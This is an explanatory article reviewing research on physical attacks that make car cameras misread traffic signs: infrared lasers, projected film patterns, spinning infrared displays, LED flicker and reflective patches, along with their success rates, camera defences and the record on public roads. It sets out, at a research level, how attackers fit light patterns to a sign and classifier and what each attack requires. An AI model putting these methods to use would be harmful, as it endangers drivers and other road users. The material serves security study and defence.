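A driver may notice a flickering lamp, especially at dusk, but people can't see near-infrared light. Many camera sensors record it, and three research groups have used this against traffic sign recognition. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Reflections*, put a spot of infrared laser light on part of a sign. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, projected an infrared mosaic onto the whole sign. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, placed a spinning infrared display in front of the sign. Unlike the flickering lamp, these attacks don't use the rolling shutter, so the attacker doesn't have to time the light to a camera's frames or track the car, but still has to fit the light to the sign.

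### Light that only the camera records

People see light with wavelengths up to about 760 nanometres, but typical image sensors also respond to near-infrared light, from about 780 to 1,000 nanometres. The colour filters over the sensor's cells let some of this light through, which adds to the red, green and blue readings. Where the light falls, the picture turns purple, magenta or orange, depending on the sensor.

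Most cameras have another filter that blocks infrared light, so that their colours match what people see. Some car cameras leave it out because infrared light improves the picture at night and makes lane markings easier to detect. When Kühr and colleagues filmed their display using the same sensor with and without the filter, the display disappeared from the filtered picture.

It is unclear how many cars have cameras without an infrared filter. Sato and colleagues write that manufacturers seldom disclose this. Zimmer and colleagues write that most modern vehicles often lack the filter, naming the Tesla Model 3 and systems by Mobileye and Mercedes. For the Tesla, both teams rely on Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), who in *I Can See the Light* shone infrared light straight at the camera to create a false traffic signal. At least some car cameras do have the filter, since Sato's group tested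 two and one had its filter removed.

Infrared light also changes a sign's colours differently from visible light. Zimmer's group photographed signs with and without an infrared lamp, in surroundings from fairly dim to fairly bright, and fitted a simple rule for each colour channel:

*I*′ = *I* + *k*·*I*ᵣ

*I* is the reading without the lamp, *I*′ the reading with it, and *I*ᵣ the reading in the red channel without the lamp. The factor *k* is largest for red and shrinks as the surroundings get brighter. The rule assumes that paint reflects infrared about as well as red light. The table applies the rule to the invented paint from the earlier example, with invented factors of 0.6 for red, 0.3 for green and 0.4 for blue.

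| Surface | Daylight only (red, green, blue) | With infrared light |
|---|---|---|
| Red field | 0.50, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.20, 0.25 |
| White letters | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 1.28, 1.04, 1.12 |
| Black digits | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.08, 0.07, 0.07 |

A visible blue lamp barely changes the red field of a stop sign, but infrared light makes it paler and pinker. In the blue channel, the letters drop from 16 times as bright as the field to about 4.5 times as bright. On a speed limit sign, the light hardly changes the black digits but tints the white background around them.

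The colours also depend on the camera and the surroundings. On the main camera in the laser study, the blue channel rose by at least 30 steps more than red or green on a scale of 255. The same camera recorded the laser spot as orange in bright surroundings and purple in dim ones.

### How the teams fitted the light to the sign

Sato's group photographed a sign with and without the laser spot and subtracted one picture from the other to isolate the spot's contribution. They added this difference to a picture of the sign at many positions, sizes and strengths, and searched for the combination that most reduced the classifier's confidence in the right answer. The attacker needs the model's scores but not its internals, and cannot choose which wrong answer the classifier gives. In *WIP* (short for "work in progress"), a pilot published in 2023, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that the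 spot's effect depended on the paint under it, so they had to model it again for each colour on the sign.

The mosaic in the film study is much more detailed than a round spot. An infrared lamp lights the sign through a transparent film, and small squares printed on the film block the light from parts of the sign. In the physical tests, the squares could go in any of 256 positions on a 16 by 16 grid, compared with a handful of bands for flickering light. The search started with randomly placed squares, moved some of them, and kept each change that brought the classifier closer to the wrong answer. It averaged over many distances, angles and brightness levels. The extra detail made targeted attacks possible, and the team still needed only the classifier's scores.

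The spinning display is a bar of infrared lights that rotates fast enough to look transparent when the lights are off. In a long exposure, the moving lights merge into a bright disc or into two slices of one. The exposure has to last at least one full turn:

*t*ₑ ≥ 1 / *f*

Here *f* is the number of turns a second. At 50 turns a second, the exposure must last 20 milliseconds. The display is an attack for dusk and night, when cameras use long exposures, whereas the flickering lamp needs short ones.

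Because the display emits its own light, the sign's paint doesn't limit the display's colour. The attack resembles lens injection in this way, but the display also covers part of the sign, as a sticker does. Kühr's group calls the attack "sign-agnostic" because it works at the level of the sensor and doesn't rely on what the sign means. The mechanism doesn't depend on the sign, but the team still calculated where to put the display for each sign and classifier. They pasted pictures of the display onto a photograph of the sign at every point of a grid, varied the size, brightness and viewing angle at random, and counted the wrong answers at each point. On a German 30 km/h sign, the best position differed between the two classifiers, so they tested both positions.

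### Success rates at a standstill and from a moving car

Sato's group tested the laser on two real aluminium signs, a stop sign and an American 25 mph sign. At 3 metres in a dim room (100 lux), the fitted spot made every detector and classifier they tried miss or misread the sign in every trial. Outdoors, they drove towards the signs from 12 metres away at up to 13 km/h, by day and by night. With their main camera, the classifiers misread the speed limit in at least 99% of frames and the stop sign in more than 80%. The spot covered 7% to 17% of the sign in the outdoor tests.

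The stop sign is harder to attack because the spot stands out less against red than against white. A spot fitted at 100 lux worked on the speed limit sign at every light level up to 300 lux, but its success on the stop sign fell sharply above 230 lux. After refitting the spot for daylight of about 980 lux, the team succeeded on the stop sign too. The spot is therefore fitted to the surrounding light as well as to the sign.

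Zimmer's group set five goals and made ten patterns for each. They counted how many of the ten patterns worked on a stationary camera, both indoors and in a car park, with about 1,000 lux on the sign. They also drove past the sign, starting 30 metres away, and measured the share of frames in which the attack succeeded.

| Goal | Indoors | Car park | Moving car, 10 km/h | Moving car, 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
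| Speed limit read as a lower one | 100% | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed limit read as a higher one | 100% | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any wrong class | 100% | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign not detected | 100% | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

These are the strongest results for making a classifier mistake a road sign for a chosen wrong class, since the attack needs neither the camera's timing nor the classifier's internals. Each stationary figure is based on only ten patterns, so a 90% rate means that one pattern failed. Causing any wrong class should be easier than causing a chosen one, yet it succeeded in fewer frames from the moving car. The team attributes fluctuations in these tests to small differences in the driving path and to the hours the tests took.

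The infrared teams worked in much weaker light than full daylight. A level of 1,000 lux is about an eighteenth of the figure Lovisotto and colleagues give for a sunny day. In the film study's simulations, the attack's success fell steeply above about 3,000 lux, and Sato's group says its laser would need far more power in strong sunshine.

Kühr's group tested the display with a stop sign and the 30 km/h sign, filming each for 30 seconds from 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres. With the display in its calculated position in front of the stop sign, one classifier (ResNet-50) misread at least 99.7% of frames at every distance, and the other (ConvNeXt small) misread between 41% and 100%. With the 30 km/h sign, both classifiers misread 2% to 17% of frames at 5 metres but 41% to 100% from farther away.

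The flickering lamp, by contrast, works best close to the sign. A car would probably correct the error that the display caused if it read the speed limit again at close range, although the team points out that this leaves little time to react. It might not correct the error if it kept its first reading.

The team also ran tests in the dark, with car headlights adjusted to the legal standard. The attack's success rate at 5 metres rose in most cases because the camera lengthened its exposure, which made the infrared light look stronger. But when the display showed two slices in front of the stop sign, the ConvNeXt classifier misread only 0.2% of frames at 15 metres and 7% at 20 metres, because the exposure was too short to record the full shape. In an indoor car park, the team drove towards the 30 km/h sign at up to 10 km/h with a smaller display, 15 centimetres across. Over five drives and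 seven classifiers, the share of misread frames ranged from 23% to 98%.

### Infrared light without a fitted pattern

Each team also tested light that was not fitted to the sign. In the film study, the infrared lamp without the film shifted the colours that the sensor recorded, but the classifier still read the sign correctly. In simulations, randomly placed squares succeeded about half as often as optimised ones.

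In Sato's pilot, the fitted laser spot succeeded every time, while a spot aimed at random places on the sign succeeded in 6.75% of pictures of the stop sign and 34% of pictures of the speed limit sign. In the 2024 study, the random spot succeeded 0% to 20% of the time on the stop sign and 10% to 100% on the speed limit sign, depending on the model. An appendix to the same paper reports success rates of 20% or less for both signs, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The 100% result came from a detector that also did poorly on ordinary pictures, so it is weak evidence of the spot's effect.

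Kühr's group deliberately chose a poor position for the display, over part of the letter S on the stop sign. The table compares this position with the calculated one, using the full disc in both cases.

| Classifier | Position | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Calculated | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | Over the S | 1.5% | 5.3% | 85.8% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt small | Calculated | 40.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
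| ConvNeXt small | Over the S | 0% | 0% | 1.2% | 63.0% |

At 10 metres, the same light on the same sign fooled the classifiers in every frame from some positions and hardly ever from others. Position mattered less at 20 metres, probably because the sign is smaller in the picture and the glare around the display covers more of it.

Whether people can see the light is therefore separate from whether the attack depends on the sign. Infrared light is invisible on any surface because of its wavelength, but the error depends on how the recorded pattern combines with the sign. Kühr's group also built a display with visible colours. Blue, cyan and magenta discs made the stop sign unreadable to the model in every frame at all four distances. The red disc, which was closest to the sign's own colour, was among the least effective and caused no errors at 5 metres.

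### Other signs, classifiers and cameras

None of the three teams tested a pattern made for one sign on another. Zimmer's group writes that their approach is general because it exploits no particular shape, colour or texture. In simulated attacks meant to make speed limits be misread as 20 km/h, the success rate ranged from 81% to 99%, depending on the original limit. But the search produced a new pattern for each picture, so these results show that the method works on many signs, without showing whether a single pattern would.

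The results varied between signs, even with a new pattern for each one. In simulations, the classifier for German signs misread speed limits as the highest limit in up to 99.9% of cases, but misread a stop sign as a speed limit in at most 76%. The yield sign, which had resisted the flickering lamp, was again among the harder signs to attack. In a separate outdoor test, the film attack caused it to be misread as a priority road sign 70% of the time.

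The wrong answers are sometimes the same, although no particular one was targeted. In the indoor tests of the largest display, "no vehicles" was the most common wrong answer in 13 of 16 combinations of classifier, shape and distance for the stop sign, and in 8 of 16 for the speed limit sign. The German "no vehicles" sign is a red ring around an empty white disc, and a bright disc on a sign with a red border could well look similar. Simulations had predicted other answers for the stop sign, such as "road work". With the laser, most misread speed limit signs were classified as stop signs. In the night drives with the main camera, the speed limit sign's wrong label matched the simulated one in at most 31% of frames.

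There is more evidence on whether a pattern works on a classifier other than the one it was made for:

- Laser spots fitted to the speed limit sign fooled three other types of classifier every time. For the stop sign, spots made with one classifier failed on all three, and spots made with another worked on only one.
- The film patterns succeeded in 95% to 98% of simulated cases on their own classifier and in 56% to 77% on others. These were untargeted attacks in very dim light, and the team didn't report a transfer test for targeted ones.
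- Kühr's group showed the recordings of the 30 km/h sign to five more classifiers, which misread at least 87% of frames from 10 metres or farther. They gave the stop sign recordings to ten more models. At 5 metres most of these made no errors, while at 20 metres nearly all failed in every frame. One classifier trained on German signs stayed mostly correct even there.

Patterns transfer fairly well between cameras. Nine of ten film patterns that worked on one camera also worked unchanged on a second with a different sensor. The team expects the same of other unfiltered sensors because they are similarly sensitive to near-infrared light. The laser attack succeeded in at least 90% of indoor cases on each of four cameras. On two of them, however, the simulation predicted the wrong label for the speed limit sign because the spot's colour differed between sensors.

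## What is known from cars and cameras in ordinary use

Most cars that read traffic signs do it to help the driver keep to the speed limit. The camera reads the limit, the dashboard shows it, and some cars also sound a warning or adjust the cruise control. In the European Union, Regulation 2019/2144 has required intelligent speed assistance in every new car since July 2024. The system works out the limit from the camera, a digital map or both, and alerts the driver or reduces power when the car exceeds it. The driver can override the system. A misread sign may therefore make one car display the wrong limit and another slow down. Nearly all the experiments described so far measured only the output of a model that the researchers ran themselves, not these effects on a car.

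### Printed attacks on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's traffic sign recognition. The team altered printed speed limit signs without access to the car's software, and the signs consistently fooled the car in ordinary driving. The study did not show whether other cars would fail in the same way.

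Wang and colleagues tried published attacks on four production cars, in 30 combinations, and only two worked. An attack could succeed 100% of the time against a particular function, but that success did not carry over to other cars. All the attacks were printed patterns, so the study gives no direct evidence on lamps, lasers or infrared displays. The closest evidence is the openpilot test, in which a flashing lamp disturbed the display of a driver-assistance unit in a parked car.

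The low success rate has at least two plausible causes. Researchers usually design a pattern using a model they have, and a manufacturer's model may respond differently. The second cause, suggested by Wang's group, is the memory for signs that they found in three of the four cars.

A newer printed attack succeeded far more often. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make posters that look like street art or a logo but that a car recognizes as a traffic sign. They designed the posters using an open-source detector, then drove two production cars past them on a sunny afternoon, ten times for each arrangement, while a person in the back seat watched the display. The cars showed a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" sign in 97% of runs. After each run, the team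 drove away and made sure the car's memory was clear, so that a sign left over from one run would not be counted as a success in the next.

These results conflict less than the two percentages suggest. Ma's group had a stronger attack, and they also chose to make a sign appear, which is the kind of attack that a car's memory helps.

### How sign memory changes the odds

Suppose an attack works in a share *p* of frames, the car could register the sign in any of *n* frames, and one frame is enough. If success in one frame is independent of success in the next, the chances over the whole approach are

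hiding a real sign: *pⁿ*

making a false sign appear: 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

Over the 48 frames of an approach at 50 km/h, an attack that hides a sign in 90% of frames succeeds only 0.6% of the time, while one that produces a false sign in 10% of frames succeeds 99.4% of the time. Ma and colleagues use this effect to discuss their weakest result, the night test, in which detectors read the stop sign poster as a stop sign in 47.8% of frames. They argue that a car with sign memory would still register it every time.

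Real software may wait for several frames that agree, and that changes the result drastically. The table uses the same invented rates.

| Agreeing frames in a row before the car registers a sign | Real sign stays hidden (attack works in 90% of frames) | False sign registers (attack works in 10% of frames) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 65% | 35% |
| 3 | 96% | 4% |

So a success rate per frame is little guide to the effect on a car without knowing how its software confirms a sign, which manufacturers don't generally publish. It also matters whether the attack's failures are independent from frame to frame. In the lamp experiments by Guo's group, they clustered at long range. A cluster of clear frames could satisfy even a strict confirmation rule, and the car would then register the sign despite the attack's high average success rate.

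A car's memory of early correct readings can defeat an attack that makes it misread a sign, but memory can also help the attacker. If the car stores the wrong sign class, it could keep acting on the error after the attacker's lamp is off.

Some cars also check camera images against other information. In Ismail (2026), *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, an article about printed commands that mislead driving software, the supplier Mobileye describes a majority vote among camera, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) on whether to brake. That would help with a phantom obstacle, but radar can't read a speed limit. For signs, Mobileye says it also uses maps built with data from many vehicles, and its system gives less weight to a sign that looks new and that other cars did not obey. The company was defending its own product and gave no test results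 for either check.

### Flashing emergency lights

Light can disrupt a car's camera even when nobody intends an attack. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied how the flashing lights of police cars, ambulances and fire engines affect object detection. They did so because of 16 crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. Investigators named driver distraction as a main cause, and the technical causes are not public.

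The team mounted flashing lights bought online on ordinary cars and filmed them with seven commercial driver-assistance cameras. Two were built into cars, a 2023 Tesla Model 3 and a model from an unnamed manufacturer, and the other five were add-on units for the windscreen. The team then ran four widely used object detectors on the recordings. A detector gives each object a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software ignores objects that score below a chosen threshold.

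In a 30-second recording from the Tesla's camera, the lights were off for the first half and on for the second. With the lights off, the detectors found the car with a confidence above 0.9. With the lights on, the confidence of three detectors fluctuated, at times falling below 0.4. In one pair of frames, one detector's confidence was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on. The team found these fluctuations with all seven cameras.

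Feldman's group traced the swings to flare, the stray light that a bright source scatters inside a lens. The flare came and went with the flashes and changed the car's colours in the picture. A light sensor pointed at one of the lamps recorded a rhythm of about 1.3 cycles a second, and the detectors' confidence rose and fell at the same rate. The flashing is visible to the naked eye and far slower than the flicker that produces bands in a rolling-shutter camera. Among deliberate attacks, the effect is closest to lens injection, since the light reaches the lens directly and the harm does not depend on what else is in the scene.

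The type of lamp made a large difference. The team tested 14 flash patterns, seven on a blue lamp and seven on a red and blue one. With the blue lamp, the detector Faster R-CNN still found the car in 90% of frames at a strict threshold of 0.9, but with the red and blue lamp, a fifth of its scores were below 0.4. The team also tried three trackers, programs that follow an object from frame to frame, but none filled the gaps in detection.

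Darkness made the effect worse, as it did with FLASH. The team recorded a car from 5 metres away every 15 minutes as daylight faded. The lowest score from Faster R-CNN was 0.95 in the brightest conditions and 0.59 in complete darkness. Both scores would pass a threshold of 0.5, so in this set-up the lights made detection of the car less certain but did not necessarily hide it.

Feldman and colleagues could not test the detectors that Tesla uses, and they say that their findings may not match what happened in the crashes. They analysed footage of parked cars and did not record whether any car braked or gave a warning. They also leave open why radar did not prevent the collisions in the cars that had it. The best sign that the problem extends beyond their recordings is that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration told them it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded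 appropriately to flashing emergency lights in their path.

The team then tested four existing methods for removing flare from the pictures. All four left the average confidence below 0.6, and three took 40 milliseconds or more per frame, longer than the 33 milliseconds between frames at 30 frames a second. The team's own method, Caracetamol, combines a fast flare remover with a detector retrained on night scenes with added artificial emergency lights. On real videos it raised the average confidence of the detector YOLOv3 from 0.50 to 0.71. The flare remover alone did not help (0.48), and retraining alone helped only a little (0.54). However, the combination also reduced the share of scores above 0.8 from 24% to 7%.

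The experiments measured the detection of vehicles, not signs. The same flare would presumably affect a sign next to a parked police car, but at 1.3 cycles a second the lights go through about two full cycles while a car at 50 km/h approaches from 32 m to 10 m. A car that remembers signs would have a chance to register the sign in the clearer moments between flares. Such memory is less useful for the police car itself, which the software must first detect.

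### Why LED lights flicker on camera

LED flicker was a problem for car cameras long before anyone used it for an attack. Many LED lamps control their brightness by switching on and off rapidly, which is called pulse-width modulation. According to *ISET-LFM* (2026), such a light looks steady to people above 90 cycles a second. A camera with a short exposure can still catch it while it is off.

If a traffic light flashes 100 times a second and stays on for 1 millisecond each time, a sensor row that collects light for 1 millisecond misses the flash completely 80% of the time. A lamp 30 cm across and 20 m away covers about 60 rows on the camera that Guo's group used. The shutter passes over those rows so quickly that in about six frames out of ten none of them catches any of the flash, and the traffic light appears to be off.

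Sensor makers describe LED flicker as a safety problem. OMNIVISION's *Solving Automotive LED-Flicker & HDR Imaging Challenges* lists missed road signs, missed traffic signals, and confusion between turn signals and headlights among its consequences. According to onsemi, flicker can also disrupt software that reads the number on a digital speed sign or the colour of a traffic light. Both companies sell sensors that reduce flicker, so they have a reason to stress the problem, but the mechanism follows directly from how a camera collects light.

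The simplest remedy is to expose each row for at least one full cycle of the lamp. At 90 cycles a second that means 11.1 milliseconds, and the row then collects the same amount of light whenever its exposure starts. In daylight this is far too long for an ordinary pixel. The surveillance camera that Köhler's group tested set its exposure to 32 microseconds on a sunny day, so 11.1 milliseconds would collect about 350 times as much light and turn the picture white. Long exposures also blur anything that moves.

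Manufacturers have changed the pixel to reduce flicker. A split pixel has two light-sensitive elements of different sensitivity, and the less sensitive one can collect light for much longer before it fills up. OMNIVISION also mentions a design that stores the overflow in an additional capacitor, and another, called chopping, that adds components to filter the signal. None of these designs removes the problem of movement. According to *ISET-LFM*, split pixels reduce flicker but increase motion blur.

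Engineers now have a common way to measure the result. The standards body IEEE set up a working group on the image quality of car cameras, P2020, and IEEE's *P2020 white paper* (2021) lists LED flicker as the subject of its first subgroup. The finished standard, published as IEEE (2025), runs to 310 pages and covers flicker and flare as well as contrast, noise and dynamic range. One of the group's measures, the flicker modulation index, compares the brightest and darkest readings:

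FMI = 100 × (*X*max − *X*min) / (*X*max + *X*min)

A lamp that disappears completely in some readings scores 100, and one that looks steady scores 0. According to Image Engineering's *Image Quality Factors*, the standard's main measure is the modulation mitigation probability, which describes how well a camera suppresses the flicker. The company makes test equipment, and some of its engineers belong to the working group.

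### What flicker reduction would do to an attacker's bands

A long exposure would weaken the bands from a flickering lamp for the same reason that it steadies the image of a traffic light. Suppose an attacker's lamp is as strong as the surrounding light and flashes for 0.3 milliseconds. At a 1-millisecond exposure, rows that catch the whole flash are 30% brighter than their neighbours, and the flicker modulation index is about 13. At 11.1 milliseconds, those rows are 2.7% brighter, and the index is about 1.3.

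The band also becomes too wide to form a pattern. By the band-count calculation, less than half a band would fit on a sign 20 m away, so the whole sign would have nearly the same tint. Targeted attacks with the lamp already failed at an exposure of 4 milliseconds.

An attacker could try to slow the pattern down to suit the longer exposure, but then people might notice it. The lamp built by Guo's group avoids visible flicker by repeating its pattern at least 100 times a second. With an exposure of 11.1 milliseconds, one pattern would have to last about 14 milliseconds at 32 m and 20 milliseconds at 10 m. It would then repeat only 72 and 50 times a second, which is within the range where some people see flicker. The flicker that such a camera records as steady light, above 90 cycles a second, is much the same flicker that a driver cannot see.

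This protection works only to the extent that the camera uses the long exposure. A split-pixel camera may still take part of its picture from the more sensitive element, which can have a short exposure, and bands would remain sharp in that part. The merged picture depends on how the software weights the two elements. *An analytic-numerical image flicker study to test novel flicker metrics* (2021) lists the camera's exposure time, readout timing and HDR scheme, and the light's frequency, waveform and colour, among the factors that decide how much flicker a camera records. Two cameras that both advertise flicker reduction could therefore record quite different bands.

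Long exposures that keep LED lights from flickering in the image might also help a different attack, the spinning infrared display. The display needs an exposure as long as one full turn, which confined it to dusk and night. At 90 turns a second, 11.1 milliseconds would be enough, so a camera that uses such an exposure by day could record the whole disc. Sunlight would still weaken the display, and an infrared filter would block it.

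All of this is calculated, and there seems to be no published experiment in which someone pointed an attacker's lamp at a sign and filmed it with a flicker-reducing car camera. Tests for ordinary flicker are not a full substitute. In a presentation on measuring flicker, the test-software company Imatest (2020) assumed that the lamp and the camera both have regular timing and that the exposure scheme is the same in every frame, but an attacker's lamp can change its colours and adjust its pattern as the car approaches.

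### The record on public roads

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case in which someone used light, visible or infrared, to make a car misread a traffic sign on a public road. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes sign attacks, all by researchers. In one, they used only a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier read it as 80. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, includes an article about altered stop signs, but it concerns the 2017 sticker research by Eykholt's group.

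People do interfere with self-driving cars, using much simpler means than light attacks. In San Francisco in 2024, a man tried to cover the sensors of a stopped robotaxi, which effectively disabled it with passengers inside, as Griffith reports in *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack*. In Denver, police say, one man has egged Waymo robotaxis about 30 times since September 2026, sometimes after blocking them with his own car or with traffic cones. According to Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, the district attorney's office did not think he had committed a crime, because there was no damage. Waymo says cleaning a car can cost up to $2,000.

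These cases suggest that light attacks may be rare partly because there are easier ways to interfere with a car. A person who wants to stop a robotaxi can stand in front of it, while making it misread a sign takes electronics, knowledge of the camera and often a lot of preparation. In most cars, a driver would also be there to notice. Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, with their cameras recording, and the company has apparently not reported an attack of this kind. If such attacks were common and had serious effects, someone would probably have come across one.

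An occasional attack could easily go unrecorded. A lamp leaves nothing behind once the attacker takes it away, whereas a sticker stays on the sign. A driver who sees the wrong speed limit on the dashboard will probably blame the car, since sign-reading systems make mistakes anyway. Someone would have to save and examine the camera's pictures to find bands or an infrared spot, and most drivers have no reason to. Even for the 16 Tesla crashes, the reports with the cars' footage and the detectors' behaviour are not available online, although a video of one crash is public.

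It is also unclear who would receive a report. When Feldman's group told Tesla about the effect of emergency lights, Tesla thanked them but replied that adversarial changes to the environment were outside its bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for reporting security flaws. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore reasonable evidence against frequent attacks with visible consequences, but weak evidence against rare ones. It is not evidence about whether an attack would work on a production car, because a method can work for years before anyone has a motive to use it.

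## How the threat compares with printed stickers

None of the light experiments described so far made a production car misread a sign. Printed signs and posters have done so several times since *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported the first case in 2019. Besides success rates, a threat model covers what an attacker has to know, carry and risk, and light and print differ a great deal on those points. Printed attacks have also changed since Eykholt's group put black and white stickers on a stop sign.

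### Naturalistic patches

An ordinary adversarial patch looks like noise or graffiti. Researchers make naturalistic patches by searching among the pictures an image generator can produce, so the patch still looks like a picture of something. In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D’Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) printed patches showing a peacock, a dog and a bear and tested them on a small vehicle with its own camera and detector.

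The test conditions favoured the attack. The team designed the patches on a larger detector of the same family and trained both detectors on the same pictures, which they had adapted to the vehicle's camera. They put each patch on a stop sign in three places, parked the vehicle at five distances and averaged the detector's confidence over 15 seconds. The table shows the change in confidence for the largest patches at four of the distances.

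| Distance | Confidence, clean sign | White square | Black square | Naturalistic patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.36 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.04 to −0.15 |
| 0.60 m | 0.79 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.04 to −0.11 |
| 0.90 m | 0.90 | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.00 to −0.01 |

The patches had a clear effect up close and almost none at 0.9 metres, where they cover few pixels. A plain white square had three quarters of the best patch's effect at 0.3 metres, and a plain black one had more effect than any of the three pictures at 0.6 metres. Much of the effect therefore probably comes from covering part of the sign.

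The team reported only the detector's confidence, not how often it missed signs. Average confidence stayed above 0.4 even at 0.3 metres, while Guo and colleagues used a default threshold of 0.25 for a detector of the same family. At that threshold, the vehicle would on average still have found the sign.

### Patches that headlights switch on

Traffic signs shine at night because their surface sends light back towards its source. Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Trapped by Their Own Light*, stuck patches of this retroreflective material on signs, matching each patch to the colour underneath. The patch blends in by day, but at night it reflects the approaching car's headlights and the camera records a bright shape.

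The team measured four materials, modelled them in 3D graphics software and used a computer search to choose the patch's position and size. The search needed only the model's scores, and it favoured patches that lowered the model's confidence in the right answer at night but kept it high by day. In simulation, randomly placed patches fooled the models at most 24% of the time, while optimised ones fooled most models at least 80% of the time. One detector still recognised the stop sign almost every time.

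The researchers then drove towards real signs at 5, 15 and 25 km/h. Patches on a 65 mph speed limit sign worked in at least 96% of frames at every distance from 15 to 50 metres. On the stop sign, they worked best from far away. The paper's headline figure of at least 93.4% beyond 35 metres holds at 5 km/h, but one classifier's error rate dropped to 87% at 25 km/h. Within 20 metres, the same classifier misread as few as 28% of frames. The team attributes the weaker results at close range to the steeper angle, which returns less light to the camera.

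Two production cars from 2024, a Toyota Yaris and a Nissan e-Note, also often failed to recognise a patched 30 km/h sign. The team drove each car past it 20 times at 5 km/h. The patch cut the Yaris's recognition rate from 95% to 40% and the Nissan's from 90% to 25%. In one pictured case the Yaris kept displaying the previous limit of 50, and in another the Nissan showed 60. The speed was unrealistically low, but it gave the cars plenty of time, 36 seconds per approach, to read the sign correctly. Wang and colleagues had seen almost no effect from older printed attacks on production cars, although the original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6%.

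The patch was also hard to see. Fifty people rated, on a five-point scale, how unnatural various signs looked. Unaltered signs scored 1.81, the reflective patches 2.04 on average, and earlier kinds of patch at least 3.69. The ratings included night scenes with the patch active.

The effect depends on how dark it is. The stop sign patches worked in 41.5% of pictures at 1,170 lux, 86% at 900 lux and 100% at 530 lux, about ten minutes before sunset. The speed limit patches still worked in over 90% of pictures at 4,000 lux. The team attributes the effect to the material, which reflects the headlights' beam back towards the car.

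### What each attack needs and what it can do

Reflective patches reduce light's advantages over print because they are inconspicuous by day and need nobody on site. The table compares these patches and older stickers with the two kinds of light attack. "Not measured" means none of the named studies tested the point.

| | Sticker on the sign | Light shone on the sign | Light sent into the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
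| Knowledge of the sign | Eykholt and colleagues designed each pattern for one sign. Etim and Szefer found positions that worked on three, in edited pictures. | Guo and colleagues computed a signal for each sign. One signal on several signs: not measured. | Domeke and colleagues and Köhler and colleagues needed none. Yan and colleagues had to know a traffic light's colour and position. |
| Knowledge of the model | Eykholt and colleagues used its internals. Tsuruoka and colleagues used only its scores. | Guo and colleagues and Zimmer and colleagues needed at least its scores. | Domeke and colleagues and Köhler and colleagues needed none. |
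| Knowledge of the camera | Little. Tsuruoka and colleagues photographed their materials with the target's type of camera. | Guo and colleagues needed the lens, sensor size, resolution, frame rate and rough exposure. Kühr and colleagues needed a camera without an infrared filter. | Domeke and colleagues needed to know only that it merges successive exposures. The bands of Köhler and colleagues need a rolling shutter. |
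| Access to the sign or car | Eykholt and colleagues had to touch the sign. | Guo and colleagues needed none for an arbitrary error, but a sensor inside the car for a chosen one. | Domeke and colleagues needed none. |
| Equipment and presence | Tsuruoka and colleagues list reflective sheeting at $80 to $724 a square metre. Nobody has to stay. | Guo and colleagues kept a lamp and a distance sensor at the roadside during the approach. | Köhler and colleagues spent under $90. Domeke and colleagues had to keep the lamp aimed at the camera. |
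| Control over the wrong answer | Eykholt and colleagues chose the class. Tsuruoka and colleagues sought any error. | Guo and colleagues and Zimmer and colleagues could choose, but only some classes for each sign. | Yan and colleagues chose the colour of a traffic light. For signs, Domeke and colleagues and Köhler and colleagues: not measured. |
| Cars affected | Every passing car records the patch, but Wang and colleagues saw few effects on production cars. | Guo and colleagues could attack one car at a time. Production cars: not measured. | Domeke and colleagues tested one driver-assistance camera in a parked car. Production cars: not measured. |
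| Switching off | Sayles and colleagues note that a sticker's effect is fixed. The patches of Tsuruoka and colleagues do little by day. | Sayles and colleagues could turn the flicker into a steady glow. | Domeke and colleagues switched the lamp off for their control recordings. |
| Trace left | The patches of Tsuruoka and colleagues stay on the sign, though few people would notice them. | Guo and colleagues left no mark on the sign. The bands remain in any saved video. | Domeke and colleagues left no mark on the sign. Glare or dark frames remain in any saved video. |
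| Working conditions | D’Urso and colleagues saw an effect only up close. Tsuruoka and colleagues needed headlights and dim surroundings. | Guo and colleagues needed an exposure below about 2 milliseconds and no direct sun on the sign. | Domeke and colleagues needed near darkness and a few metres' distance. Yan and colleagues reached over 40 metres with a laser. |

The lens column covers only light attacks. A sticker or scratch on the lens requires access to the car, stays on the lens and affects only that car.

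### Three cars approach one stop sign

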